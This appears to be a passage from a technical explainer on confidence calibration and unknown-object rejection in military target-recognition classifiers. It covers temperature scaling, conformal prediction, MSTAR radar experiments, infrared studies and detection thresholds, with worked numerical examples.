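Suppose a classifier gives an object raw scores of 4 for missile launcher, 1 for fuel truck and 0 for crane. A temperature of 1 leaves these scores unchanged. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, so the launcher's share is 54.6 out of 58.3, or 0.94. A temperature of 2 halves the scores to 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are then 7.4, 1.6 and 1.0, and the launcher's share falls to 0.74.

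| Temperature | Scores after division | Launcher | Fuel truck | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The label is "missile launcher" in every row because dividing the scores by a positive number never changes their order. Temperature scaling therefore does not change accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. As the temperature grows, each of the three shares approaches one third.

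To choose the temperature, engineers run the finished network on labelled images that it did not train on. They then find the value of T that gives the lowest average penalty, using the same negative logarithm as in training. Suppose 100 such images all produce the scores 4, 1 and 0 in some order, and the highest-scoring class is right for 74 of them, the second for 16 and the third for 10. The average penalty is 0.95 at a temperature of 1, 0.75 at 2 and 0.78 at 3. The best value is very close to 2, where the shares nearly match how often each class was right.

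Guo and colleagues found that this one number reduced the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Finding it takes a fraction of a second. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it fitted the quirks of a small set of images.

Now suppose the classifier receives overhead images, on which its top label is right only 25% of the time, and these also produce the scores 4, 1 and 0. The fitted temperature is still 2, so the confidence is still 0.74, when it should be 0.25. The fitting procedure used only the classifier's accuracy on oblique images, so the temperature doesn't reflect the classifier's accuracy from another angle or through cloud.

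Even an engineer who knew about the new angle could not fully correct the scores with a single temperature. With three classes, the highest score is always at least one third, so no temperature can lower it to 0.25. A single temperature also cannot suit both views. A temperature of 5 gives a confidence of 0.50, which is about the average accuracy if half the images are oblique and half are overhead. The scores would then be 24 percentage points too low for the oblique images and 25 points too high for the overhead ones.

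Researchers have known about this limit for years. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differed from the training data. They found that temperature scaling works on familiar data but frequently fails after even a moderate change in the data, according to a summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026).

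Temperature scaling can still help when the images change. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced the ECE of a conventionally trained network from 41.9% to 5.7% on satellite images from a different region. It helped less on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, reducing the ECE from 23.5% to 17.2%. On corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet, another photograph collection, it raised the ECE from 25.8% to 36.2%. A temperature helps on new images only if they need roughly the same correction as the images used to set it.

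### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

In an August 2026 study, Lehmann and colleagues tested geospatial foundation models. Developers train these large networks on satellite or aerial images, which are closer to military imagery than photographs of cats and cars are, and then adapt them to many tasks. The study's tasks are civilian, such as recognising types of land use. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers on such models and found none that reported a measure of calibration.

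Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 encoders, the parts of networks that turn images into lists of numbers called embeddings. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The last, a baseline, used untrained random filters. The researchers left every encoder unchanged and trained only a simple final layer, so that differences in the results would come from the encoders. They used four image collections for classification, with 10 to 45 classes each, and five others for labeling every pixel.

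They then altered the test images in the classification sets in three ways, each at five severity levels. Simulated cloud and shadow covered from about 20% to all of the pixels, simulated sensor noise increased steadily, and motion blur smeared each image over 3 to 21 pixels. The correct labels stayed the same, so the alterations represent changed conditions, not unknown classes. The table gives averages over the four classification sets at the middle level.

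| Condition | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, photograph-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud and shadow | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

On clean images, the two groups of encoders were almost equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Every alteration lowered accuracy and made nearly all the models overconfident, the satellite-trained ones more than the others. The numbers for cloud and noise are of the same order as Simpson's, which makes his account more plausible even without published data.

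The 16 encoders' calibration rankings on clean images were almost unrelated to their rankings under cloud. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) but the lowest under the middle grade of cloud (0.09).

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on 400 clean images from each collection and kept it fixed, as a developer without any cloudy images would have to. Under middle-grade cloud, temperature scaling raised the average ECE of the satellite-trained models from 0.400 to 0.403 and that of the photograph-trained models from 0.241 to 0.251. The effect on some individual models was larger, lowering the ECE of Prithvi, a satellite-trained model, by 0.066 and raising Swin-Tiny's by 0.069.

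On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% of labels raises accuracy on the rest. As the corruption became more severe, this gain shrank to zero, and for a few models it turned slightly negative. Many of the wrong labels had high confidence, so dropping the least confident ones did not remove them.

Lehmann and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the difference between the two groups. When they corrupted an image, the embeddings of the satellite-trained encoders changed less than those of the other encoders, although accuracy fell by about as much. The final layer therefore received nearly the same input and produced nearly the same high scores. The evidence is a correlation across a small number of models, and Panopticon is an exception, because its embeddings also changed little but it was the least overconfident encoder on heavily altered images.

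The study is a limited guide to the Air Force test. Its cloud, noise and blur are simulated, and it does not vary the viewing angle. Lehmann and colleagues also did not retrain the encoders for the task. Retraining them might improve calibration, but nobody has tested this for these models under these conditions.

### Ensembles and other ways to adjust confidence

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and its output is the average of their shares for each class. Suppose three networks classify an overhead image. One gives 0.90 to "fuel truck", another to "crane" and the third to "missile launcher", and each gives 0.05 to each of the other two classes. The average is 0.33 for each class, so disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. If all three make the same mistake, the average for the wrong class is still 0.90.

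Lehmann and colleagues built ensembles of five final layers and got partial and uneven gains. At the middle grade of cloud, the ensemble lowered OLMo-Base's ECE from 0.44 to about 0.35. It helped Prithvi slightly at that grade but raised its ECE at the highest one. All five members used the same embedding from one unchanged encoder, which probably limited how much their predictions could differ.

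Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found more favourable results in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and wildlife photographs from different places, so most of the changes in the images were real rather than simulated. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and changed images, and worked best when each member was calibrated before their predictions were averaged. Classifiers fine-tuned from a foundation model were also consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

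For a single network, the most effective step in their study was adding a small number of unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the calibration set. With this addition, a simple method did as well as more elaborate methods designed for changed conditions. But improvements on changed images often came with worse calibration on familiar ones.

Lehmann and colleagues found the same trade-off with another method. They replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, which uses a probability distribution over many possible functions instead of one fixed set of weights. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Whether the method is worth using depends on how often the system will encounter cloud.

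A temperature that varies with the image might avoid the exchange. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, developed one for detectors in self-driving cars. Their method estimates how closely the features of a detected object resemble those of correctly detected objects in training, and adjusts the temperature accordingly:

T(object) = T × [1 + γ × tanh(s × d)]

Here d measures how typical the object's features are compared with the calibration data, s is a fitted number that sets the direction and strength of the adjustment, and γ limits its size. The value of tanh stays between −1 and 1. With T = 2 and γ = 0.5, the temperature ranges from 1 to 3, so the confidence for raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 ranges from 0.94 down to 0.61. Beemelmanns and colleagues report better calibration than standard methods in both familiar and changed conditions, with a camera and with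 a laser scanner. The method works only if the features change noticeably when the input does, but the embeddings of several satellite-trained encoders changed little under cloud.

### Recalibrating with images from the new setting

All these methods try to avoid needing labelled images from the new setting, but the problem is much easier when some are available. Suppose the Air Force had taken 100 overhead images of known objects, and the program had labelled 25 of them correctly at an average confidence of 0.90. The true accuracy from overhead would then probably lie between 17% and 35%, which is precise enough to show that the confidence scores are useless there.

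Engineers can use the same images to correct the scores. Histogram binning, one of the older methods that Guo and colleagues compared, sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy measured in its bin. If 80 of the 100 labels scored above 0.85 and 20 of those 80 were right, any later overhead image that scores above 0.85 gets a confidence of 0.25. With three classes, this method can lower the confidence in the chosen label below one third, which temperature scaling cannot do.

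Recalibration of this kind makes the confidence scores match the program's accuracy but does not make the program better at recognising missiles. It would still be wrong three times out of four, but a system with a threshold of 0.80 would now reject these labels instead of acting on them. To raise accuracy, the developers would have to train the program on overhead images.

The labelled images must also match the setting where the system will be used. If they all come from clear days, the corrected scores will again not account for cloud. Someone also has to know what each image really shows, which is difficult for objects in territory an opponent controls.

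### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and comes with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Developers choose an error rate α. With α = 0.10, the guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α = 0.90

where X is a new image, Y its true class and C(X) the set of labels.

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with labelled images not used in training. With 99 such images, the developers calculate a strangeness score for each, for example 1 minus the share that the classifier gave to the true class, and take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for any new image contains every class with a share of at least 0.15. An image with a share of 0.94 for missile launcher gets the set {missile launcher}. One with 0.74 for missile launcher, 0.16 for fuel truck and 0.10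 for a third class gets {missile launcher, fuel truck}. The larger set indicates more uncertainty, and a system could treat it as a reason for rejection.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, its strangeness score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, and whenever it is, the set includes the true class. This guarantee holds for any classifier, including an inaccurate or overconfident one, although a poor classifier will produce large sets.

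The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new image and the calibration images could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations of this assumption are common and that the sets can then miss the promised rate. In the Air Force test, the calibration images would presumably have been oblique. In an overhead image of a real launcher, the correct label might receive a share of only 0.03 while "fuel truck" received 0.95. The set would then contain only "fuel truck", which is wrong, and the 90% guarantee would no longer apply.

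Coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right answer, can fall far below its target when the data change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied conformal prediction to several prediction tasks, with a coverage target of 90% and COVID-19 as its example of a change in the data. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% across tasks on validation data, and from 12% to 100% on the changed test data. Statistical tests detected a change in the data for every task, so they could not distinguish the tasks where coverage fell from those where it held. The study used tables of data rather than images, so its exact figures do not carry over to target recognition.

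The guarantee is also only an average over all images, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns. If 90 of every 100 vehicles are trucks and 10 are launchers, prediction sets that always contain the right answer for trucks and never for launchers still reach 90% coverage. If the mix then changed to equal numbers of each, coverage would fall to 50%, breaking the guarantee even though the vehicles looked the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this kind of failure by resampling a test set to change the share of each class, and recommends a new calibration set for each setting.

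Other methods try to work with less data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model on recent labelled data from the new setting to find inputs on which the old classifier is likely to fail. It doesn't need the original training data. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use unlabelled images from the new setting, with provisional labels from the classifier. They derive a lower bound on coverage that depends on how well the classifier did on the original data and how far the images have changed. In their experiments on digits and small photographs, the method recovered part of the lost coverage, but the prediction sets became larger.

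## Radar and infrared experiments on unknown vehicles

Temperature scaling, ensembles and conformal prediction all assume that the right answer is among the classifier's classes. If a vehicle belongs to none of them, every label is wrong, and the only correct response is to reject it. Researchers call the task of correctly labeling objects from known classes and rejecting all others open-set recognition.

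Military researchers have studied the task mainly with radar and infrared images. Much of the radar work uses one set of images from the 1990s, so the strengths and faults of that set affect much of what the field has learned.

### The MSTAR radar images

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public set of radar images of military vehicles. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes it as a key benchmark for academic research over three decades.

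The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received at many points along an aircraft's path into one picture. Each pixel records how strongly a patch of ground or metal reflected the signal. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points in grainy noise, and only an experienced analyst can tell similar vehicles apart.

MSTAR contains ten types of vehicle:

- two tanks (T-62 and T-72)
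- an infantry fighting vehicle (BMP-2)
- three wheeled armoured vehicles (BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70)
- a self-propelled howitzer (2S1)
- an anti-aircraft gun on tracks (ZSU-23)
- a military truck (ZIL-131)
- a bulldozer (D7)

The vehicles sit in the centre of the images, and the radar viewed them from every side, but the collection is otherwise narrow. According to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), a single sensor from Sandia National Laboratories made the images, in one frequency band and with one polarisation. In the standard test, researchers train a classifier on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test it on images from 15 degrees. The two views are nearly the same, and modern networks label almost every vehicle correctly. A harder version uses test images from 30 degrees, where the pattern of bright points changes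 considerably.

Another problem is that a classifier can do well on MSTAR partly by recognising the field in which a vehicle stood. Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods reached high scores by using background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites their work and reproduces the effect with a modern network.

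Background can also distort a test of unknown vehicles. If a new vehicle stands on ground that was absent from the training data, a detector may flag the ground, and the test will count this as detecting the vehicle. The same detector could then miss that vehicle on familiar ground. The newer ATRNet-STAR collection includes official tests with changes of scene, angle, frequency band and polarisation, which makes it easier to separate these effects.

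### Withholding some of the classes

To test how a classifier handles unknown vehicles, researchers train it on some of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and withhold all images of the others. They then test it on all ten. They calculate a score for how familiar each test image looks and check whether the known types score higher than the withheld ones.

A detector's performance is usually summarized by the AUROC, which here is the probability that it scores a random known vehicle as more familiar than a random unknown one. A second measure is the share of unknown vehicles that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a software collection for comparing such detectors, uses both.

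Researchers also distinguish near from far OOD inputs. Near inputs belong to new classes but otherwise resemble the training images, while far inputs also differ obviously in style. For a classifier trained on seven MSTAR vehicles, an eighth vehicle from the same collection is near, and a handwritten digit is far. Many inputs lie in between. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a graded series, with simulated MSTAR vehicles, real ones seen from 30 degrees, greyscale photographs of everyday objects and pure noise.

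### Highest softmax value and energy

The simplest familiarity score is the confidence score, the highest softmax probability. It requires no extra training, but it works only if unknown objects get low confidence. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that unknown objects can take far more forms than any training set covers, and that some of them get high confidence.

Softmax makes this more likely because it leaves no probability for an unknown class (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*).

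The energy score avoids one part of the problem by using the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. It is based on this quantity, called log-sum-exp:

L = log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The sum in brackets is the softmax denominator. Researchers usually define energy as −L, so a familiar object has low energy and a high L.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one vehicle raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, and another 0, −3 and −4. The differences between the scores are the same, so softmax gives both vehicles a top confidence of 0.94. But the exponentials of the scores add up to 58.3 for the first vehicle and 1.07 for the second, so L is 4.07 for the first and 0.07 for the second. With a threshold of 2, a system would accept the first vehicle and reject the second. It would also accept the earlier example's tank (L = 4.19) and reject the excavator (L = 1.19),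 although softmax gave both 0.83.

The energy score works when unfamiliar objects have lower raw scores overall. They often do, because an object that lacks the features of every known class does little to raise any score. Hodge and colleagues cite work by Liu and others showing that energy tracks the density of the training data. But ordinary training does not ensure that unfamiliar objects get lower raw scores. The training penalty depends only on the softmax shares, so adding 4 to every raw score of an unfamiliar object would leave the penalty unchanged, but the energy score would no longer flag the object.

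Energy is not always better in practice. Hodge and colleagues also describe work by Averly and Chao, who compared several scores of this kind on changed images and new classes. No score was best in every case, but the highest softmax value did best overall.

### Distance from the known classes and OpenMax

Other methods use the features the network computes just before its raw scores. These features represent each image as a list of numbers, and images of one class tend to form a cluster. An image far from every cluster is probably unfamiliar.

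Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this, because a class may vary a lot in one feature and very little in another. The Mahalanobis distance takes the variation into account:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of features for the new image, μ is the average for a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each feature's difference from the class average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root.

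Suppose known tanks average 10 on one feature and 5 on another, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A vehicle at (13, 5) is 3 units from the average, or 1.5 standard deviations. A vehicle at (10, 6.5) is only 1.5 units away, but that is 3 standard deviations, so its Mahalanobis distance is twice as large. The system measures an object's distance from every known class and rejects the object if the smallest distance is above a threshold.

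OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to a closed-set classifier. For each known class, it measures how far the training images lie from the class centre and fits a Weibull distribution, which is suited to extreme values, to these distances. The distribution gives the probability that a new object lies too far from the centre to belong to the class. OpenMax then moves part of the class's raw score to "unknown" before applying softmax.

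In a simplified version of the calculation, the raw scores are again 4, 1 and 0, and the object lies so far from the centre of the top class that OpenMax keeps only a quarter of that class's score. The known classes now have scores of 1, 1 and 0, and "unknown" gets the 3 points removed from the top class. Softmax gives "unknown" a share of 0.76 and the former top class 0.10, down from 0.94. The result depends on the fitted curve, and a few training images provide little information about a class's extremes.

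### Training with examples of outliers

Developers can also show the network unfamiliar images during training and penalise it for being confident about them. In this method, called outlier exposure, the training penalty has two parts:

penalty = average of [−log p(correct class)] + λ × average of [−(1/K) Σ log p(k)]

The first average covers labelled images of known objects. The second covers the outliers, for which the ideal output assigns equal probability to each of the K classes. λ sets the weight given to the outliers.

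With three classes, an outlier with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 has a penalty of 2.40 in the second part. The penalty falls to 1.10, its lowest possible value, if the network gives each class a share of one third. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence on the outliers, and developers hope it will do the same for other unfamiliar objects.

Detectors often have to learn from outliers which features separate known objects from unknown ones, but suitable outliers are hard to find. *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition* (Sisti and Bennette, 2022) compares ways to obtain them for radar and overhead images.

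### Near and far unknowns in the few-shot radar study

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) of the Air Force Research Laboratory tested outlier exposure with very little labelled data. This shortage is common in military work, where developers may have only a handful of labelled images of a target.

In the first of the method's two stages, a network learned general features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images from other public collections. About 90% of these showed ship-like objects and none showed an MSTAR vehicle. The network learned to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. Inkawhich then froze this network and trained a small classifier on its features, using 1 to 25 labelled images of each known MSTAR vehicle. One version of the classifier also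 used the unlabelled images from the first stage as outliers.

In the hardest rejection test, Inkawhich randomly chose seven MSTAR vehicle types as known and withheld the other three. The easier tests used handwritten digits, random noise and simulated radar images of vehicles. The familiarity score was the highest softmax probability at a temperature of 100. The table shows the AUROC with 25 labelled images per class, averaged over 250 runs.

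| Unfamiliar input | Basic training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated vehicles, three backgrounds | 0.525 to 0.683 | 0.872 to 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |

The basic classifier did worst on random noise, which a person would find easiest to tell apart from a real vehicle. Its AUROC of 0.213 means that when a noise image was paired with an image of a known vehicle type, the classifier was more confident about the noise in about 79% of pairs. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves the explanation to later work. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on 175 images has learned nothing about images unlike those, so its scores for them are arbitrary and may be high.

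Outlier exposure almost completely solved this problem, although the outliers included neither digits nor noise. It helped much less with the withheld vehicles, where the AUROC rose by only 0.023. This seems reasonable, since a classifier can learn from images of ships what radar images of other things look like, but those images contain little information about the difference between a T-62 and a T-72.

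Adding labelled images of the known vehicles helped more. With outlier exposure and one image per class, the AUROC for withheld vehicles was 0.560, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.672 with 5 images, 0.762 with 10 and 0.840 with 25. Detection of the other inputs changed much less. A system apparently has to learn the known vehicles in detail to recognise that a similar one is new.

Yang and colleagues compared methods on photographs and concluded that extra outlier examples seemed unnecessary or needed further study. They also concluded that scores added to an already trained network were generally no worse than methods that required new training. Their conclusion about outlier examples may be compatible with the radar results, because a network trained on 50,000 photographs has far more information about its known classes than a classifier trained on a few dozen radar images.

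### Known vehicles seen from a new angle

The same study shows why changed conditions make unknown classes harder to reject. Inkawhich compared the familiarity scores of known vehicles at 15 degrees, known vehicles at 30 degrees and withheld vehicles. The known vehicles at 15 degrees mostly scored higher than the withheld ones, but those at 30 degrees also scored low, and their scores overlapped heavily with those of the withheld vehicles.

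A threshold that rejects most of the withheld vehicles therefore also rejects most of the known vehicles at 30 degrees. A threshold low enough to accept those known vehicles also accepts many of the withheld ones. Inkawhich concludes that this design cannot provide both high accuracy at the two angles and reliable rejection.

Rejecting most known vehicles at 30 degrees is arguably right, because the classifier was not trained on images of them from that angle, but it would also discard many correct labels. In a separate test with four classes and 25 training images of each, the classifier was still 81% accurate at 30 degrees. Whether losing these labels is acceptable depends on how harmful a wrong label is compared with no label.

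Hodge and colleagues describe the same conflict in autonomous systems generally. A detector sensitive enough to notice a slightly different class also tends to react to noise and small changes in conditions. They suggest several monitors, since a system may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a new one.

### Infrared images of Army vehicles

*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) uses infrared images rather than radar. The US Army released the images for research on target recognition, and they cover 11 classes, including tanks, armoured vehicles, a towed gun, a pickup and an SUV.

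Their method leaves the existing classifier unchanged and adds a second network. The second network learns from the same images of known vehicles, without any outliers, and produces a score for each class. The system compares each score with the average and standard deviation for known vehicles of that class, then multiplies the result by the classifier's confidence. The system rejects the object if the highest product is below a threshold.

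Cuellar and colleagues divided the classes in three ways. The table shows their results with the smaller of two network designs.

| Known classes | Unknown classes | Accuracy on known | AUROC | Best rival's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | Pickup, SUV, T-72, ZSU-23 | 83% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Five tracked types | Six wheeled types | 79% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 70% | 0.87 | 0.80 |

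The second network clearly improved rejection in all three tests, but when the wheeled vehicles were the known ones, two of the three rival methods labelled them more accurately, at 76% and 80%. A buyer would have to decide whether better rejection was worth more errors on known vehicles.

The tracked and wheeled tests also show that human categories are an unreliable guide to how near or far an unknown vehicle is from the training data. The AUROC was the lowest of the three tests when the classifier was trained only on tracked vehicles and the unknowns were pickups and SUVs, which a person might expect to be easy to tell apart from tracked vehicles. Shrinking every image to 32 by 32 pixels may have removed much of the difference between wheels and tracks. Hodge and colleagues call this a feature gap, in which two objects differ greatly in meaning but share the texture or shape that the network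 uses.

Greater accuracy on known classes did not guarantee better rejection either. In the first test, a larger network raised accuracy from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82. Vaze and others had earlier found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes tended to reject unknown ones better. The infrared result is an exception on one data set, so developers have to measure rejection separately.

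In the study's comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs, each of the three rival methods has a reported accuracy and AUROC with identical digits (78.13% and 0.7813, for instance), which suggests a copying error. The infrared figures do not have this pattern.

### Ships and aircraft

Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, studied a classifier that separates ships from clutter in optical satellite images. They wanted to let an operator know whether to believe the classifier's label. They compared OpenMax with two models based on binary classifiers, one of which took the object's category into account. Both of these models identified unknown images better than OpenMax did.

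All these experiments start with an image of a single object, but a fielded system has to find the object first. Xiao, Li and Wang (2024), in *OSAD*, studied this detection step using radar images of aircraft. Detectors trained on known aircraft either labelled an unknown aircraft as a known type or treated it as background. In the second case, the system never calculates a rejection score, so it cannot use one to flag the aircraft as unknown.

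Their own detector uses an object's position and shape to find candidates that need not resemble a known type. It raised the average precision for unknown aircraft from 0 to about 18%. Average precision combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are right, and a perfect detector scores 100%, so most of the problem remains unsolved.

### What happens when known and unknown classes change places

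The choice of which classes to withhold can determine the result. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a classifier on five MSTAR types (the 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70) and treated the D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131 and ZSU-23 as unknown. They repeated the experiment with the two groups swapped, using a quarter of the available training images both times.

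| Method | AUROC, first arrangement | AUROC, groups exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| OpenMax | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Lee and Kim's version of Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The Mahalanobis distance looked like a good detector in the first arrangement but was slightly worse than guessing in the second, although the sensor, the ten vehicles and the network design were the same. At a true positive rate of 95%, its false positive rate rose from 32% to 94%, close to the 95% expected from random guessing. The highest softmax value also separated the groups well in the first arrangement, but much less clearly in the second.

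Lee and Kim's own method subtracts the features of training images from those of the new image and examines the differences. They expected the subtraction to cancel background clutter that the images share. Subtraction made the distance method less dependent on the arrangement, but an AUROC of 0.63 is still poor.

Reporting only the first arrangement would have given a misleading impression of the Mahalanobis distance. Averaging over many random choices, as Inkawhich did, reduces this risk. There are 120 ways to choose seven vehicle types from ten, and 250 runs can cover most of them. But every choice draws on the same ten types, so the average may not apply to other types.

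Hodge and colleagues similarly found in their review that the performance of detection algorithms depended heavily on the unknowns chosen for the test. They also report that incorrect training labels reduced the overall performance of 20 detection methods, many of which could not separate misclassified known objects from unknown ones. Military developers may struggle to avoid such labels because they often cannot inspect the vehicles in their images.

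### Setting the threshold

How many unknown vehicles pass a detector depends on its threshold and on how many of them the system encounters.

Suppose a system encounters 900 known and 100 unknown objects, and its detector accepts 95% of the known objects and 20% of the unknown ones. It accepts 875 objects, of which 20 (about 2%) are unknown. It rejects 125, of which 45 (36%) are known objects that the classifier might have labelled correctly.

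The next table applies the same detector to other mixtures of 1,000 objects.

| Known | Unknown | Known objects rejected | Unknown objects accepted | Unknown share of accepted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 45 | 20 | 2% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 100 | 17% |
| 100 | 900 | 5 | 180 | 65% |

The last row might describe a classifier for a few types of military vehicle on a road full of civilian traffic. The detector stops 80% of the unknown objects, but most of the objects that pass it are still unknown, and the classifier gives each of these a wrong label.

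A stricter threshold lets fewer unknown objects through but rejects more known ones. Cuellar and colleagues leave the user to set it according to the risks of the application. The system's response to a rejection also matters, since it may alert an operator, observe the object again or carry on despite the rejection.

Choosing the threshold is harder without examples of unknown objects. Developers often set it from the known training images, for instance at the largest distance between any training image and its class. Lee and Kim used this rule for the Mahalanobis distance, and the results varied greatly with the number of training images. With all the training images, the system handled 99% of known test images correctly but only 9% of unknown ones. With a tenth of the images, it rejected every unknown vehicle but handled only 2% of the known ones correctly. The detector ranked the images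 fairly well in both cases, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.85, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

Developers can reduce this problem by setting the threshold on images of known objects that the network did not train on. This fixes the share of known objects the network will accept under the same conditions. But developers can estimate how many unknown objects will pass only by testing some.

### Why calibration helps little

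Calibration on known classes does not make a confidence score of 0.90 mean a 90% chance of being right when unknown classes are present. If it did, a user could ignore the reason for any doubt, and a separate detector might be unnecessary.

Suppose a classifier gives every object a confidence of 0.90 and correctly labels 90% of known objects. Given 60 known and 40 unknown objects, it correctly labels 54 of the known ones and none of the unknown ones. Its overall accuracy is 54%, so its confidence is 36 percentage points too high, even though it is perfectly calibrated on the known objects.

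In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) measured this effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on six randomly chosen classes and tested it on all ten, using a threshold to reject unknown classes. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.346 to 0.230. In a test without unknown classes, it reduced the ECE from 0.069 to 0.011. With OpenMax instead of a simple threshold, accuracy was slightly higher, but the ECE after temperature scaling was still 0.197.

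The remaining error is large because the temperature is fitted to images of known classes, and no single temperature suits both known and unknown classes, just as none suited both the oblique and overhead missile images. The figures may differ for radar, but the arithmetic above applies to any sensor.

### Why no detector works for every unknown

No detector can work for every unknown vehicle, although a better score or a larger training set may help with many of them. Any useful detector has to accept images of known vehicles, so it will miss an unknown type whose images all fall among those it accepts. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about what the unknown objects look like.

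If a manufacturer puts new equipment on the hull of a known vehicle, the new version and the original may produce almost the same pattern of bright points in a low-resolution radar image. The image then lacks the information needed to tell them apart, and no processing can recover it.

Detectors can still be useful despite this argument, because it concerns the worst possible unknown, and most real ones probably differ from the known classes in some visible way. Inkawhich's detector ranked known and withheld vehicles correctly in 84% of pairs, so its scores are useful evidence, but not proof, that a vehicle is familiar. Developers cannot test on every unknown type, and a good result on some types does not show how large the errors on others could be.

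The number of test images can hide this uncertainty. If a detector accepts 20 of 100 images of unknown vehicles, the 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate is about 13% to 29%, assuming that later unknowns come from the same mixture of types. If the 100 images show only three types of vehicle, they are closer to three observations than to 100 for predicting how the detector will perform on a fourth type.

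### Assurance within a stated operating domain

Safety engineers reply that a system does not have to work everywhere. Hodge and colleagues base their review on the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions a system is meant to work in. Developers use it to derive requirements for the classifier and the detector, test them by independent means, and present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The safety case does not support any claim about the system outside that domain.

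For a radar classifier, the domain might specify the sensor, viewing angles between 15 and 17 degrees, open grassland, the known vehicle types and a list of other vehicles likely to appear there. Developers could then require the detector to accept 95% of known vehicles and no more than 5% of each listed unknown type. A tester can check both rates. The requirement does not cover every possible unknown, so the argument in the previous section does not rule it out.

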